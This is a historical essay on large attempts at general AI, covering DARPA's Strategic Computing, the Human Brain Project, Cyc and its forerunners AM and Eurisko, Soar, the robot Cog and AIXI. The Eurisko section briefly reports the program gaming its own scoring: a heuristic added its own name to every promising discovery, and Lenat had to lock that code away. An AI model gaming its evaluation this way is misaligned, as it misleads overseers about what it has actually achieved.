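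Teknowledge and IntelliCorp had both proposed to combine many techniques that researchers had tried separately, such as reasoning under uncertainty, planning, and explaining conclusions. Neither could get them all to work together in one product. Teknowledge's system was late and deficient, and IntelliCorp's researchers each solved their own part of the problem. Both companies went back to building custom systems for individual clients. Frederick Hayes-Roth, who had led the work at Teknowledge, wrote in 1993 that this generation of technology had "no hope of producing a robust and general human-like intelligence".

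The program did much better on some narrower goals. By the end, its speech systems could recognize 10,000 words of continuous speech from any speaker, in moderate noise. The navy used two expert systems from the program for planning and analysis. The pilot's associate ended early but yielded some useful components. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that one logistics program, DART, was valuable enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the initiative had spent on AI.

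DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing and then withdrew its funding, and their verdict does not flatter the agency. They conclude that the program never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, and that it failed because its parts did not connect. The second conclusion needs some qualification, because some of the most important parts, such as general-purpose vision, did not exist yet. Apollo's engineers could connect millions of parts because those parts existed or were within reach. Roland and Shiman themselves grant that research of this kind requires invention as well as connection.

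### Lisp machines and the funding cuts

Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language McCarthy invented in 1958. In the early 1980s, several companies sold Lisp machines, computers with hardware designed to run it. More powerful general-purpose workstations then took over the market, much as ordinary microprocessors overtook ICOT's machines in Japan. Some customers were also tired of Lisp itself. General Motors, a major investor in Teknowledge, insisted that the company write its expert systems in C, a much more widely used language.

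The Lisp machine makers sold equipment to a field that was disappointing its investors. Companies like Teknowledge and IntelliCorp were releasing products much more slowly than their backers had expected. Many businesses kept using expert systems, but investors had paid for a technology that could be extended quickly to new subjects, and each new subject still required long and expensive rule writing.

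Government money also became scarce. Federal budget cuts had already reduced Strategic Computing's funding in 1986. In September 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. Schwartz thought that AI was possible in principle, but that the field lacked the basic ideas it needed and more money would not produce them. He compared the effort to rowing to the moon, which would need a different approach no matter how many rowers were added.

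Schwartz had argued that expert systems succeeded through clever programming for narrow subjects and had no general principle behind them. He summoned DARPA's contractors and gave each fifteen minutes or less to justify its funding. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Speech recognition got more money, though, because it was making measurable progress. Strategic Computing continued to receive funds, but DARPA shifted its emphasis from machine intelligence to fast computers for scientific calculation.

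Researchers called this downturn an "AI winter". Schwartz's treatment of the contractors sounds harsh, but he was largely right about the generic expert system, though less obviously so about the whole field, because nobody could know in advance which neglected line of research would supply the missing ideas.

### The Human Brain Project

Europe's attempt came a quarter of a century later and started from biology. The neuroscientist Henry Markram argued for building a detailed computer model of the brain, beginning with nerve cells and the molecules that act on them. If the model were accurate enough, it might reproduce abilities that nobody knew how to program. It would also help researchers study brain diseases, which was a large part of the project's appeal.

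The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 with a budget of €607 million. The project's brochure, *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023), says that this figure includes contributions from partners, and the European Office of Cyprus, in *Final Human Brain Project Summit* (2023), puts the EU's share at more than €400 million. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) instead describes the full €607 million as EU funding.

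The original proposal for the Human Brain Project aimed to build computing infrastructure for brain research and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* describes the goal as simulating the entire human brain on a supercomputer by 2023, a firmer commitment than the proposal's "ultimately". The project did not produce a simulated brain, though its name makes it easy to see why people expected one.

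In July 2014, early in the project, several hundred neuroscientists objected in an open letter to the European Commission that called for an evaluation of the project's management and scientific approach. Mediators then recommended fewer activities, concrete goals achievable in the time available, and more research on cognition. The project changed its leadership structure and combined its bottom-up modeling with work that started from behavior and mental functions. It increasingly concentrated on shared tools and data.

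It made good progress on these. Its researchers built a three-dimensional atlas with more than 200 maps of brain areas, and models of individual patients' brains that doctors are testing as an aid to epilepsy surgery. They also developed computers with circuits inspired by nerve cells. Much of this is available through EBRAINS, an online research platform that outlived the project.

Pipa and colleagues, who assessed the project for the Commission, are enthusiastic about these results but admit that the human brain is still not fully understood. They write that efforts to link the brain's smallest parts to behavior are at an early stage. Simulating large models cell by cell also takes more computing power than most researchers can get. So the project lacked the understanding that its original ambition required, and most of its users lacked the computing power.

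### Did the milestones push work away from generality?

The strongest evidence that demonstrations pushed researchers toward short-term solutions comes from the American land vehicle project. DARPA's Clint Kelly had asked vision researchers what they could achieve by when, and then, by his own account, "added twenty percent". DARPA later added extra demonstrations. Under this pressure, Martin Marietta chose a program that ran quickly but assumed the ground was flat. Another contractor's software for avoiding obstacles was so specialized that it worked only on roads and could not be tried in a parking lot. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, reviewing the project in 1987, called it "too much demo-driven" and complained that much of the effort went into looking for existing techniques that would get the vehicle through its next demonstration.

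Deadlines made the land vehicle narrower than it had to be, but researchers with more freedom did not know how to build general systems. DARPA funded Carnegie Mellon's own vehicle, Navlab, so that researchers could experiment without public demonstrations. They deliberately chose difficult conditions and drove slowly, at first only ten centimeters per second. In 1991 they still held that no single vision system could handle every kind of road, let alone every outdoor scene. The two companies working on the generic expert system also had a fairly relaxed supervisor for their first few years, and they didn't produce a general system either.

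The other two projects handled milestones differently. ICOT worked in stages, moving from ordinary computers to parallel ones and then to applications. Tick admired its research but wanted Japan to follow it with a permanent institute, free from pressure to produce advanced products in a limited time. The Human Brain Project could easily meet its performance targets without getting much closer to its original aim. It exceeded nine of the fifteen, particularly those that counted the institutions using EBRAINS or contributing data and models to it.

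A ten-year plan also commits people to a method before they know whether it works. ICOT spent the decade on logic programming, and DARPA focused its AI research on expert systems while largely discounting neural networks. Carnegie Mellon's next vehicle, Navlab II, used neural networks and drove on the highway at up to 62 miles per hour.

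## Could common sense be written down by hand?

In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc (from "encyclopedia") at MCC, a research consortium formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. Expert systems lacked common sense, and Lenat proposed that people type it in, fact by fact, until a program had enough to learn the rest by reading. Like the Fifth Generation, Cyc started with a ten-year plan, but Lenat stuck to his method for almost forty years.

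In the 1970s, before he set out to write common sense down by hand, Lenat tried to get programs to make their own discoveries. He built two that did so for a while but then stopped finding anything new.

### AM and Eurisko

The first was AM, his doctoral project at Stanford. Lenat (1976) describes it in *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search* as a model of one part of mathematical research, the development of new concepts. AM started with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics.

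AM stored each concept as a form with up to 25 entries, such as a definition, some examples and a number for how interesting the concept seemed. It kept an agenda of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and scored each task by adding up the reasons for doing it. It took the highest-scoring task and applied the heuristics relevant to it. A heuristic could fill in part of a form, create a new concept or add another task to the agenda.

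Under one heuristic, AM tried to generalize any concept for which it found very few examples. Two sets picked at random are rarely equal, so AM generalized equality to the looser relation of having the same number of members. If you then ignore everything about a set except its size, you have the counting numbers. AM also arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It had no information that any of these were famous. Lenat looked through the results, recognized a concept with a label like "concept-421", and renamed it "prime numbers".

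Then AM stopped making discoveries and went back to elementary arithmetic. Lenat estimated that each good discovery had used about two dozen heuristics, and that each heuristic had helped with about two dozen discoveries. Because these numbers are equal, a program with 250 heuristics should make about 250 discoveries. Lenat could restart AM by writing new heuristics, but the effect never lasted.

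Ritchie and Hanna (1984) treated the program AM as an example of a wider problem in AI research. Its performance was impressive, but its techniques were too obscure for other people to build on. They suspected that AM chose its tasks by a more complicated procedure than Lenat had described. Many of the published heuristics were also vague. For example, one heuristic counted a conjecture as interesting if AM used it "frequently", with no figure for how often that was.

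Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, replied that some of these complaints came from misreadings, and that the thesis had left out details mostly because the code behind them was trivial. They conceded a few inconsistencies and agreed that Lenat should have provided the code. But their explanation of AM's success supports the critics more than they seem to have intended. AM stored its definitions as short Lisp programs, and a small change to a mathematical function in Lisp often produces another meaningful function. So Lenat had put a good deal of mathematical knowledge into AM just by choosing Lisp. When he made the same small changes to heuristics, he nearly always got nonsense.

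(Outsiders can finally check some of this. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, recounts finding both programs in a public archive of Stanford's old files in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. seveno4, in *EURISKO*, has posted a copy of the second program that runs.)

For that second program, Eurisko, Lenat designed a new language in which small changes to heuristics were more likely to produce meaningful ones, so that the program could develop new heuristics as well as new concepts. Lenat (1983) reports results in eight fields, including number theory, chip design and naval fleets. *The Nature of Heuristics* explains the choice of fields. A discovery program has to observe the results of its own experiments, which is easiest in fields that exist entirely inside the machine, such as mathematics, programming and games.

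Eurisko became famous for winning at Traveller, a science-fiction game in which each player designed a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat entered it in a tournament in 1981. Most players brought about 20 large ships, but Eurisko's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armored with many small weapons. In a typical round Eurisko lost 15 ships and its opponent lost five. At that rate the opponent would run out of ships first, so most opponents resigned. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, and Eurisko won again.

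The journalist George Johnson notes that Eurisko's inventor, Lenat, went through its results every morning, deleting bad heuristics and adding better ones. Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win. Even so, Eurisko did transfer a little knowledge from one field to another. It had found that symmetry was a good property for computer chips, and it made its fleets symmetrical on that basis.

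Eurisko also found ways to score well without doing anything useful. One heuristic reached nearly the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of every promising conjecture. Lenat had to move part of the code where the program couldn't change it.

Eurisko eventually ran out of discoveries too. A heuristic for improving heuristics was useful perhaps a dozen times, and Lenat concluded that adding another level would only delay the point at which discoveries stopped. He thought people avoid this problem because they know so much about so many subjects that they can always find another analogy. A doctor who is stuck on an infection, for example, might think about how an army contains an enemy.

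This was a plausible guess, but there was little evidence for it. Both programs lacked common sense and stopped, but that doesn't show that common sense would have kept them going.

### The plan of 1985

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) argues that one large store of general knowledge would make programs less brittle, because a program that had no specific rule for a case could fall back on more general ones. The store would also make new knowledge easier to add. Someone entering the alloy Britannia metal, for example, could copy the entry for pewter and change only what was different.

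The plan had three stages:

1. From 1985 to 1988, a small team would encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, each of a different type, along with everything that the writers had assumed their readers knew.
2. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 people with light training would add the other 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying and editing.
3. From the mid-1990s, if the project succeeded, many expert systems would connect to Cyc, and the team would adapt it into products.

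Most of the articles were one paragraph long, and the team assumed one person could encode one paragraph a day. At 200 working days a year, 30,000 paragraphs would take 150 person-years.

Unlike most AI forecasters, Lenat and colleagues wrote down what would count as failure. In 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense entries. They expected this to fall to about one entry for every ten articles. If it didn't, they would need to rethink how they organized the knowledge. If they still had not covered the 400 types of article after a few years, they would reconsider the whole project.

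The first encyclopedia article the team worked on was three sentences about coke, the fuel, which it described as hard, gray and porous. The article left out facts that its readers already knew: coke is hard compared with coal but not with steel, both halves of a split piece of coke are coke, and nobody would make coke from coal unless the product was worth more than the ingredients. By about 1990 the team had largely given up on encoding the articles and was concentrating on the knowledge they left out.

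### Napoleon and Wellington

One of Lenat's test cases was a pair of sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." Anyone who reads them will assume that Wellington was alive in 1821 and had heard the news, though the text doesn't mention either fact. Lenat and colleagues worked through a slightly different version, which they credited to John McCarthy, and listed some of what a program would need in order to draw the same conclusions:

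- People react to an event only if they are aware of it and have some interest in it.
- To be aware of an event, a person has to be alive and either witness it or hear of it.
- A person lives for one continuous stretch of time.
- Nobody can be in two places at once.

Suppose the program takes Wellington's sadness as a reaction to Napoleon's death. The first rule implies that he was aware of the death. The second implies that he was alive when he learned of it, so he outlived Napoleon. If the program also has data showing that Napoleon died on St. Helena while Wellington was in Europe, the fourth rule implies that Wellington didn't witness the death, so he must have heard about it.

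That establishes that Wellington heard the news, but not why a reader would expect him to. To explain that, the program needs rules stating that the deaths of famous people get a lot of publicity, that enemies take an interest in each other, and that European countries were in regular contact. The rules must also give a different answer for Napoleon's barber, whose death nobody would expect Wellington to hear about. Lenat and colleagues then asked why people pass on news at all. They decided that listeners are curious and speakers want to seem important, and they began building a tree of human goals to hold such motives.

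The hardest word in the example is probably "saddened". Wellington and Napoleon were enemies, so a rule that people are glad when their enemies die gives the wrong answer. You could add an exception for old rivals who respect each other, but then the program needs information about which rivals those are. To understand two short sentences, a program needs a great many rules and a way to handle cases where they are wrong.

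### Assertions, defaults and contexts

Each statement in Cyc was written in a formal language. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives some examples in English: nobody eats while asleep, other people's noses are usually visible but their hearts aren't, and nobody remembers an event that hasn't happened yet.

Most assertions in Cyc were true only by default. From "Pingu is a bird", Cyc could infer that Pingu can fly. If someone then added that Pingu is a penguin, Cyc could withdraw that conclusion without contradiction. When two assertions supported opposite conclusions, Cyc collected the arguments on each side and compared them. The team had tried attaching a numerical certainty to each assertion but dropped the idea. Nobody knew the numbers, and the scheme would have become unmanageable with dozens of people inventing them for hundreds of thousands of rules.

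Every assertion also belonged to one or more contexts, which recorded the assumptions behind it. For example, you can see people's noses in a context where there is light, but not in one of total darkness. In some fictional contexts, vampires exist. This let the team store contradictory beliefs, as long as they were in different contexts. But by 2010 there were more than 20,000 contexts, and a trained specialist could spend several minutes finding the right one for a new assertion.

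One general rule could replace many specific ones. Cyc contained about a thousand occupations, and writing a rule for every pair, such as that surgeons are rarely masons or that doctors are rarely plumbers, would have taken up to a million rules. The team instead wrote one rule, that two occupations are more or less unrelated unless one is a special case of the other. Lenat therefore considered the number of assertions misleading, and comparisons of Cyc's size at different times are only rough.

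Drawing conclusions from all this was a separate problem. A general logic program that tries every combination of a million assertions runs into the combinatorial explosion, so the team wrote specialized inference engines for common kinds of reasoning. One might deal only with categories that exclude each other, so that it could go directly from "oaks are plants" to "oaks are not animals". *When Will Machines Learn?* (Lenat, 1989) reported two dozen such engines, and there were eventually more than 1,100. The engines posted their results in a shared workspace, where other engines could use them.

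Lenat accepted that Cyc would miss some conclusions that followed from its assertions, in return for speed and a richer language. In 2010 the team switched off the most general engine because Cyc ran faster without it. Cyc's methods became more and more specialized, and whatever generality it had came from the breadth of its assertions. Newell and Simon had instead tried to get generality from one method that worked on everything.

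Despite its breadth, Cyc still made the kind of mistake it was supposed to prevent. It once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it, because bronze stays bronze when it melts and nobody had entered the fact that statues need to keep their shape. It also inferred that everyone in the world was a friend of Lenat's, because everyone it had information about was. Each gap was easy to fix once somebody noticed it, but there was no way to tell how many were left.

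Other researchers were trying to write common sense in logic without building a complete system. McDermott (1987) describes a small community that followed the lead of Patrick Hayes, who had tried in a paper to set out what everyone knows about how liquids pour, spread and stay in containers. Drew McDermott had enthusiastically advocated this work but turned against it, largely because he came to think that little everyday reasoning is deduction. Cyc's defaults and competing arguments partly met this objection by letting the program reach conclusions that don't strictly follow from its premises, but people still had to write the arguments.

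### The forecasts

Lenat compared the work to priming a pump. People would enter knowledge by hand until Cyc knew enough that letting it learn was more efficient than continuing to type. Cyc would then learn by reading and talking with people, and by doing experiments once it reached the limits of human knowledge. In 1989 he said, only partly as a joke, that this learning would begin on September 1, 1994, exactly ten years after the project started.

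| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | About 50 million entries by the end of 1994, with Cyc then learning mostly on its own | About 1 million hand-written assertions in 1995 |
| 1995 | Very high hopes for language understanding and machine learning within ten years | In 2006, about half the sentences that a Cyc program translated from English were correct |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 30 million by the early 2020s |
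| 2001 | Everything that humanity knows by 2011, followed by experiments | Neither happened |

A rewrite around 1990 caused part of the first shortfall, though not enough to account for a factor of fifty. The old language, which used forms much like AM's, was awkward for facts such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things rather than two. Moving to a language closer to standard logic was probably the right decision, but the team had to enter a lot of material again.

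The forecasts of 2001 assumed the public would help. Lenat released part of Cyc as OpenCyc and expected people on the internet to add millions of assertions a year. They never added nearly that many. Cycorp, which had taken over Cyc in 1995, ended OpenCyc in 2017.

In 2016, Cycorp was looking for more commercial work, and Lenat attributed the timing partly to "the doneness of Cyc" (MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*, 2016). He meant that most of the knowledge still to be added belonged to particular fields, such as finance or cancer medicine. In 1989 he had written that learning would take over once a large store of common sense existed, but in 2023 people were still checking every assertion by hand before it went into Cyc.

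Lenat's estimate of how much knowledge Cyc needed also kept changing. In 1989 he estimated that a six-year-old has about a billion pieces of knowledge and thought tens of millions would be enough to prime the pump. In 1995 he wrote that the plan had been to reach critical mass with a million, which was roughly what the team had by then. In 2015, with 15 million, he considered the pump 95 percent primed. He may have had reasons for each revision, but such changes make the central claim very hard to refute, because a defender can always say that Cyc needs more knowledge.

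### Did it fail?

The most thorough account of the project, Yuxi Liu's archival essay *Cyc* (April 2025), puts the totals at about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and still shows no evidence of general intelligence.

The totals suggest that Cyc never began to learn mostly by itself. The first million assertions took about 100 person-years, or 10,000 per person-year, and the average over the whole project was 15,000. The counts are rough, and some of the later work went into software and customers' projects rather than new assertions. Still, the rate should have risen by far more than half if Cyc had been doing most of the learning.

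It's harder to say how well Cyc could reason, because Cycorp never published results on a public benchmark. This is strange, since Lenat had a favorite test, which used pairs of sentences such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". To work out who "they" are, you have to know something about police and demonstrators. Lenat argued for decades that only a system with common sense could do this reliably, but Liu could find no score for Cyc. Liu also found only four published examples of English sentences that Cyc had translated into its own language, including "Bill Clinton sleeps."

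Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, had made the same complaint in 2015. They wrote that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc, so an outsider could hardly tell what it had achieved. A company can have good reasons for keeping its results private, but Lenat spent years saying publicly that rival systems had only a veneer of intelligence, and a high score on his own test would have been the obvious way to prove it.

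Lenat's defense was mostly about reliability. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Douglas Lenat*, he pointed out that once knowledge is in formal logic, a mechanical procedure can draw the same conclusions from it that a person would. It can also show each step, so that people can check the argument. This is an advantage when a mistake would have serious consequences. But it applies only to knowledge already in the system, and the process of adding knowledge didn't scale.

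The best evidence that Cyc's breadth was useful comes from its work for the Cleveland Clinic. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had required 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already in the system before the project. If that's right, general knowledge did carry over to a new subject, as he had predicted in 1985. But the figure is his own, and it doesn't show whether a simpler system built just for the hospital would have done as well. An anonymous former employee suspected that some of Cycorp's customers would have done better with specialized systems.

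A few people outside Cycorp still saw promise in the approach. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) admits he was quite dismissive when he first met Lenat in the early 1980s. By 2019 Lenat was suggesting to him that Cyc and Wolfram's question-answering system, Wolfram Alpha, could solve the pronoun test together, but nobody seems to have tried it.

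*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), by more than thirty researchers, proposes building a new general store of knowledge for AI. The researchers compare their goal to Cyc's and write that the goal persists in the field. Some of them had worked on Cyc, so they aren't neutral judges, though they credit neural networks with much of AI's recent progress. Their proposal is some evidence that a store of checked facts would be worth having. It doesn't support Lenat's stronger claim that typing in enough facts would produce a machine that learns by itself.

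Lenat's last paper, which he wrote with Marcus in 2023, is awkward for that claim too. In 1995 he had dismissed language understanding and machine learning as "free-lunch tactics" because, he said, a program can't learn to read until it already has common sense. In 2023 he and Marcus still argued that language models are untrustworthy without something like Cyc to reason for them. But they conceded that ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose developers had never typed in common sense by hand, were often better than Cyc at understanding English. They hoped that such systems might translate text into Cyc's language.

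## Could a complete mind be built from a theory of how minds work?

Lenat thought programs mainly lacked knowledge, and he used whatever reasoning machinery would work with it. Other researchers wanted to get the machinery right first. They started from a theory of what a mind is and tried to build a complete one, expecting it to learn most of its knowledge and skill later.

Four of these attempts rest on very different theories. Soar treats thinking as a search through possible steps. The designers of the robot Cog thought intelligence had to develop through having a body and interacting with people. Marcus Hutter derived AIXI, a formula for ideal behavior, from mathematics rather than psychology. OpenCog and its successor Hyperon combine several kinds of reasoning and learning that share one memory.

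### Soar

*In Pursuit of Mind* recounts that Soar began because Allen Newell wanted a teaching tool for an introductory AI course and an excuse to learn Lisp. He ran out of time and recruited John Laird to help. They had a first version running by mid-1982, and in the summer of 1983 they and Paul Rosenbloom decided to make Soar the center of their research. DARPA was the main sponsor.

Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1986) aimed to make Soar a system that could work on the full range of tasks, use whatever methods they required, and learn about every aspect of them. They theorized that all goal-directed thinking takes place in a problem space, a set of possible situations plus the operators that lead from one to another. Newell's General Problem Solver (GPS) had used the same idea, but with one built-in method for choosing the next step. Soar has no such method, and how it searches depends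 on its rules. With a rule for preferring situations with better scores, for example, it moves toward higher scores. Its builders reproduced more than 30 search methods in this way.

Soar stored its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. Most expert systems picked one matching rule and carried it out. In Soar, all the matching rules fired at once, but they only produced suggestions, such as proposing an operator or ranking one above another. When no more rules matched, a fixed procedure used the suggestions to select an operator.

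Soar can get stuck when it has no candidate operators, has several but no basis for choosing between them, or has selected one but has no knowledge of how to carry it out. This is called an impasse, and Soar automatically creates a subgoal of resolving it. It works on the subgoal in the same way as on the original problem, so it can get stuck again and create a further subgoal.

When Soar resolves an impasse, it learns by a process called chunking. It traces back through its reasoning to find which features of the original situation the result depended on. Those features become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes the rule's action. The next time those conditions hold, the rule fires and the impasse does not occur.

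### Learning to subtract

*A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) demonstrates all this on subtraction with borrowing. Soar started with nine operators, including writing the difference in the current column, moving a column to the left, taking one from a digit and adding ten to a digit. It had no rules for choosing among them. Its goal was to have an answer in every column.

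Take 22 − 3. All the operators are candidates, so Soar reaches an impasse and starts trying them out in simulation. A teacher advises it to try writing the difference first. But Soar can subtract two digits only if the top one is at least as large as the bottom one, and 2 is smaller than 3. That is another impasse, and Soar looks for steps that would make the subtraction possible. After many more impasses it arrives at the usual procedure:

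1. Move left to the tens column.
2. Take one from the 2, leaving 1, mark the digit, and return to the ones column.
3. Add ten to the 2 in the ones column, making 12.
4. Write the difference between 12 and 3, which is 9.
5. Move left and copy down the 1, since there is nothing below it. The answer is 19.

One rule Soar learns along the way is roughly "if you are trying to write a difference and the bottom digit is larger than the top one, borrow". The rule isn't specific to 2 and 3, because the search that produced it didn't depend on the particular digits. With one or two such rules per operator, Soar can solve every multi-column problem that has a positive answer without searching. It also learns narrower facts, such as 12 − 3 = 9, and gradually fills in a subtraction table.

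Soar learned from impressively few examples, but the teacher's advice mattered a great deal. Soar's goal was to have an answer in every column, right or wrong, so without advice it could have learned a wrong procedure just as thoroughly. People had also chosen the nine operators and decided to represent the problem as columns of digits. Soar could do much more than GPS with a given task, but people still had to formulate the task.

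Rosenbloom and colleagues described chunking modestly, as a simple caching scheme that stores results for reuse. They attributed the variety of Soar's learning to the variety of problem solving that chunking could store.

### What Soar was used for

Laird and his two colleagues tried Soar on most of the standard puzzles and then on expert systems. John McDermott, who wrote XCON, had teased them about whether Soar could handle a real task, so they rebuilt part of XCON in it. They estimated that their version covered about 25 percent of XCON's functions, and they considered that enough to show that the rest was possible.

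By 1991 the system's builders could list quite specific limits:

- Soar made about ten decisions a second on a workstation, which was too slow for tasks that needed a lot of search or a very large store of knowledge.
- A programmer still chose its top-level task.
- It was poor at working out a general rule from a set of examples.
- Its language program was far from a general ability to understand English.
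- Conventional software outside Soar did the basic work of seeing and moving, and left out hard problems such as recognizing objects.

Later versions fixed the speed problem. They could make a decision within about 50 milliseconds even with millions of items in memory, and one system learned more than 10,000 rules.

The biggest Soar programs flew simulated aircraft. TacAir-Soar, built between 1992 and 1997 for military training, eventually had more than 8,000 rules. In simulation it flew every kind of tactical mission that US military airplanes flew, changed plans mid-flight and talked to other pilots in standard military language. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) lists robotics and tutoring as other uses of cognitive architectures. These are substantial achievements, but a program with 8,000 rules about air combat is closer to a very good expert system than to a general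 mind.

Rosie, a Soar program from 2011, comes closer to the original goal. A person explains a new task to Rosie in restricted English, and it learns the aim, the legal moves and any special terms. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles this way, including river-crossing puzzles like the one Newell had to program into GPS by hand. So a person could now formulate a task by talking instead of programming, at least for small games and simple robot errands.

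*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) rates Soar on 15 abilities that a human-like agent should have, with eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no". The two it lacked were a sense of self and common-sense knowledge. Although Soar had more than half of the abilities, Laird wrote that after 40 years "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". He most missed the ability to bootstrap, meaning to start from the architecture and some innate knowledge and become capable at many tasks. Rosie, an agent built in Soar, didn't get very far without close human guidance.

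Research on Soar continues, and some of it now uses other kinds of AI to supply the missing knowledge. *NL2GenSym* (2025), for example, has language models write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language.

### Cog and the case against internal models

Rodney Brooks thought projects like Soar were wrong to start with reasoning. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he pointed out that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that can see and move, and relatively little time to get from there to human reasoning. This suggested to him that perception and movement were the hard part, and that reasoning might be fairly simple once they were in place.

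Brooks also argued that robots mostly don't need an internal model of the world. A conventional robot built a map of the room, planned a path across it and then followed the plan. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the map was wrong. Brooks instead built robots from layers of simple behaviors, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, another made it wander, and a third steered it toward places it could see in the distance. These robots didn't need a map because they could react to the room as it was. The approach worked well for insect-like machines.

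In 1993 Brooks and his group at MIT began to apply this approach to a humanoid robot called Cog, which had a head, a torso and two arms, but no legs. The group expected Cog to develop in stages, roughly as an infant does, by handling objects and interacting with people. They chose a human shape in part because they thought it would give the robot human-like experience and lead people to teach it naturally.

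Cog learned to point at things by looking at a target, swinging its arm, seeing where its hand ended up and correcting the error next time. It could follow moving objects with its eyes, find faces and imitate a nod. It could also turn a crank, use a saw and pass a Slinky from hand to hand. The Slinky is a good example of Brooks's point, because the program contained no model of a Slinky. Each arm joint had a simple rhythm generator that adjusted to the forces on the joint, so the toy's shifting weight pulled the two arms into time with each other. In late experiments Cog poked objects and used their movement to work out where each one ended and the table began.

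All of this is well below the level of a two-year-old. Cog did not learn to talk, and its abilities came mostly from separate student projects that together never produced a robot with interests of its own. Work on it had stopped by 2003, and it went to the MIT Museum. The students who built its main parts graduated, and the group became more interested in newer robots such as Kismet, which specialized in facial expressions and social contact. No single failure seems to have ended the project. Wang leaves Cog out of a list of representative AGI projects because it is no longer active.

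Brooks himself suspected that everyone was missing some basic idea. In a 2001 article in *Nature*, he asked why robots and simulated organisms always seemed less alive than real organisms. He also considered three other possible explanations: researchers had a few settings wrong, their systems were too simple, or computers were too slow.

The argument against internal models is strong for a robot avoiding a chair, but much weaker for tasks that depend on things the robot can't currently sense. A robot making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, for example, would be helped by guessing that the cups are behind a closed door. Brooks never showed how layers of direct reactions could produce such guesses, and Cog didn't get far enough to test whether they could.

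### AIXI

Hutter began working on AIXI around 2000. Instead of asking how people think, he asked what the best possible agent would do if it started out knowing nothing about its world. AIXI's answer is to consider every world that a computer program could produce, discard those that don't match its experience so far, trust simple programs more than complicated ones, and choose the action with the highest expected reward. As a formula:

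$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- $k$ is the current step, and $m$ is the last step the agent plans for.
- $a$, $o$ and $r$ are the action, the observation and the reward at the step given by the small letter or number below them.
- $U$ is a universal computer. It takes a program $q$ and a list of actions, and outputs the observations and rewards that would result. Each $q$ is therefore one possible world.
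- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight, which favors short programs as in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.
- The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that reproduce the agent's whole history and then continue with one particular future. This measures how plausible that future is.
- $(r_k + \cdots + r_m)$ is the total reward in that future.
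- The other sums average over what the world might do, and each "max" assumes that the agent will take the best action available at that point. "Arg max" means the action that gives the highest value.

Suppose only two programs fit everything the agent has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. If the shorter program is right, pressing a red button earns one point and pressing a blue button earns nothing. If the longer one is right, blue earns three points and red earns nothing. AIXI gives the shorter program four times the weight, so red scores 4 × 1 = 4 and blue scores 1 × 3 = 3. If AIXI plans only one step ahead, it presses red. If red then earns nothing, the shorter program no longer fits, and AIXI switches to blue.

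Nobody can carry out this calculation in general. To find all the programs that fit, you would have to run every program and see what it outputs. Some will run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always identify which. The planning also runs into the combinatorial explosion.

Hutter therefore defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length *l* and runs each for at most *t* steps. Wang quotes Hutter describing it as more intelligent than any other algorithm within the same two limits. But the time it needs for each decision grows in proportion to *t* × 2ˡ. If *l* is just 100 bits, about enough to store "hello, world", AIXItl has around 10³⁰ programs to run.

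In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published a more practical approximation. They replaced the set of all programs with a much smaller family of predictors that use only recent history, and sampled possible futures at random instead of checking them all. Without being given the rules, the same program learned to play tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and a simplified Pac-Man. This was real generality on a very small scale. It worked because the games were small enough to predict from short strings of bits, which is not true of a video image or a conversation.

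A builder can learn from AIXI's definition that an agent should predict, prefer simple explanations and plan, but not how to do any of these with limited computation. Perfect chess, for comparison, is easy to define: look at every possible continuation to the end of the game and assume that both players always choose their best move. This definition is correct, and it implies that a chess program should look ahead. But most of the work of writing a good program is figuring out which moves to ignore, and the definition doesn't help with that.

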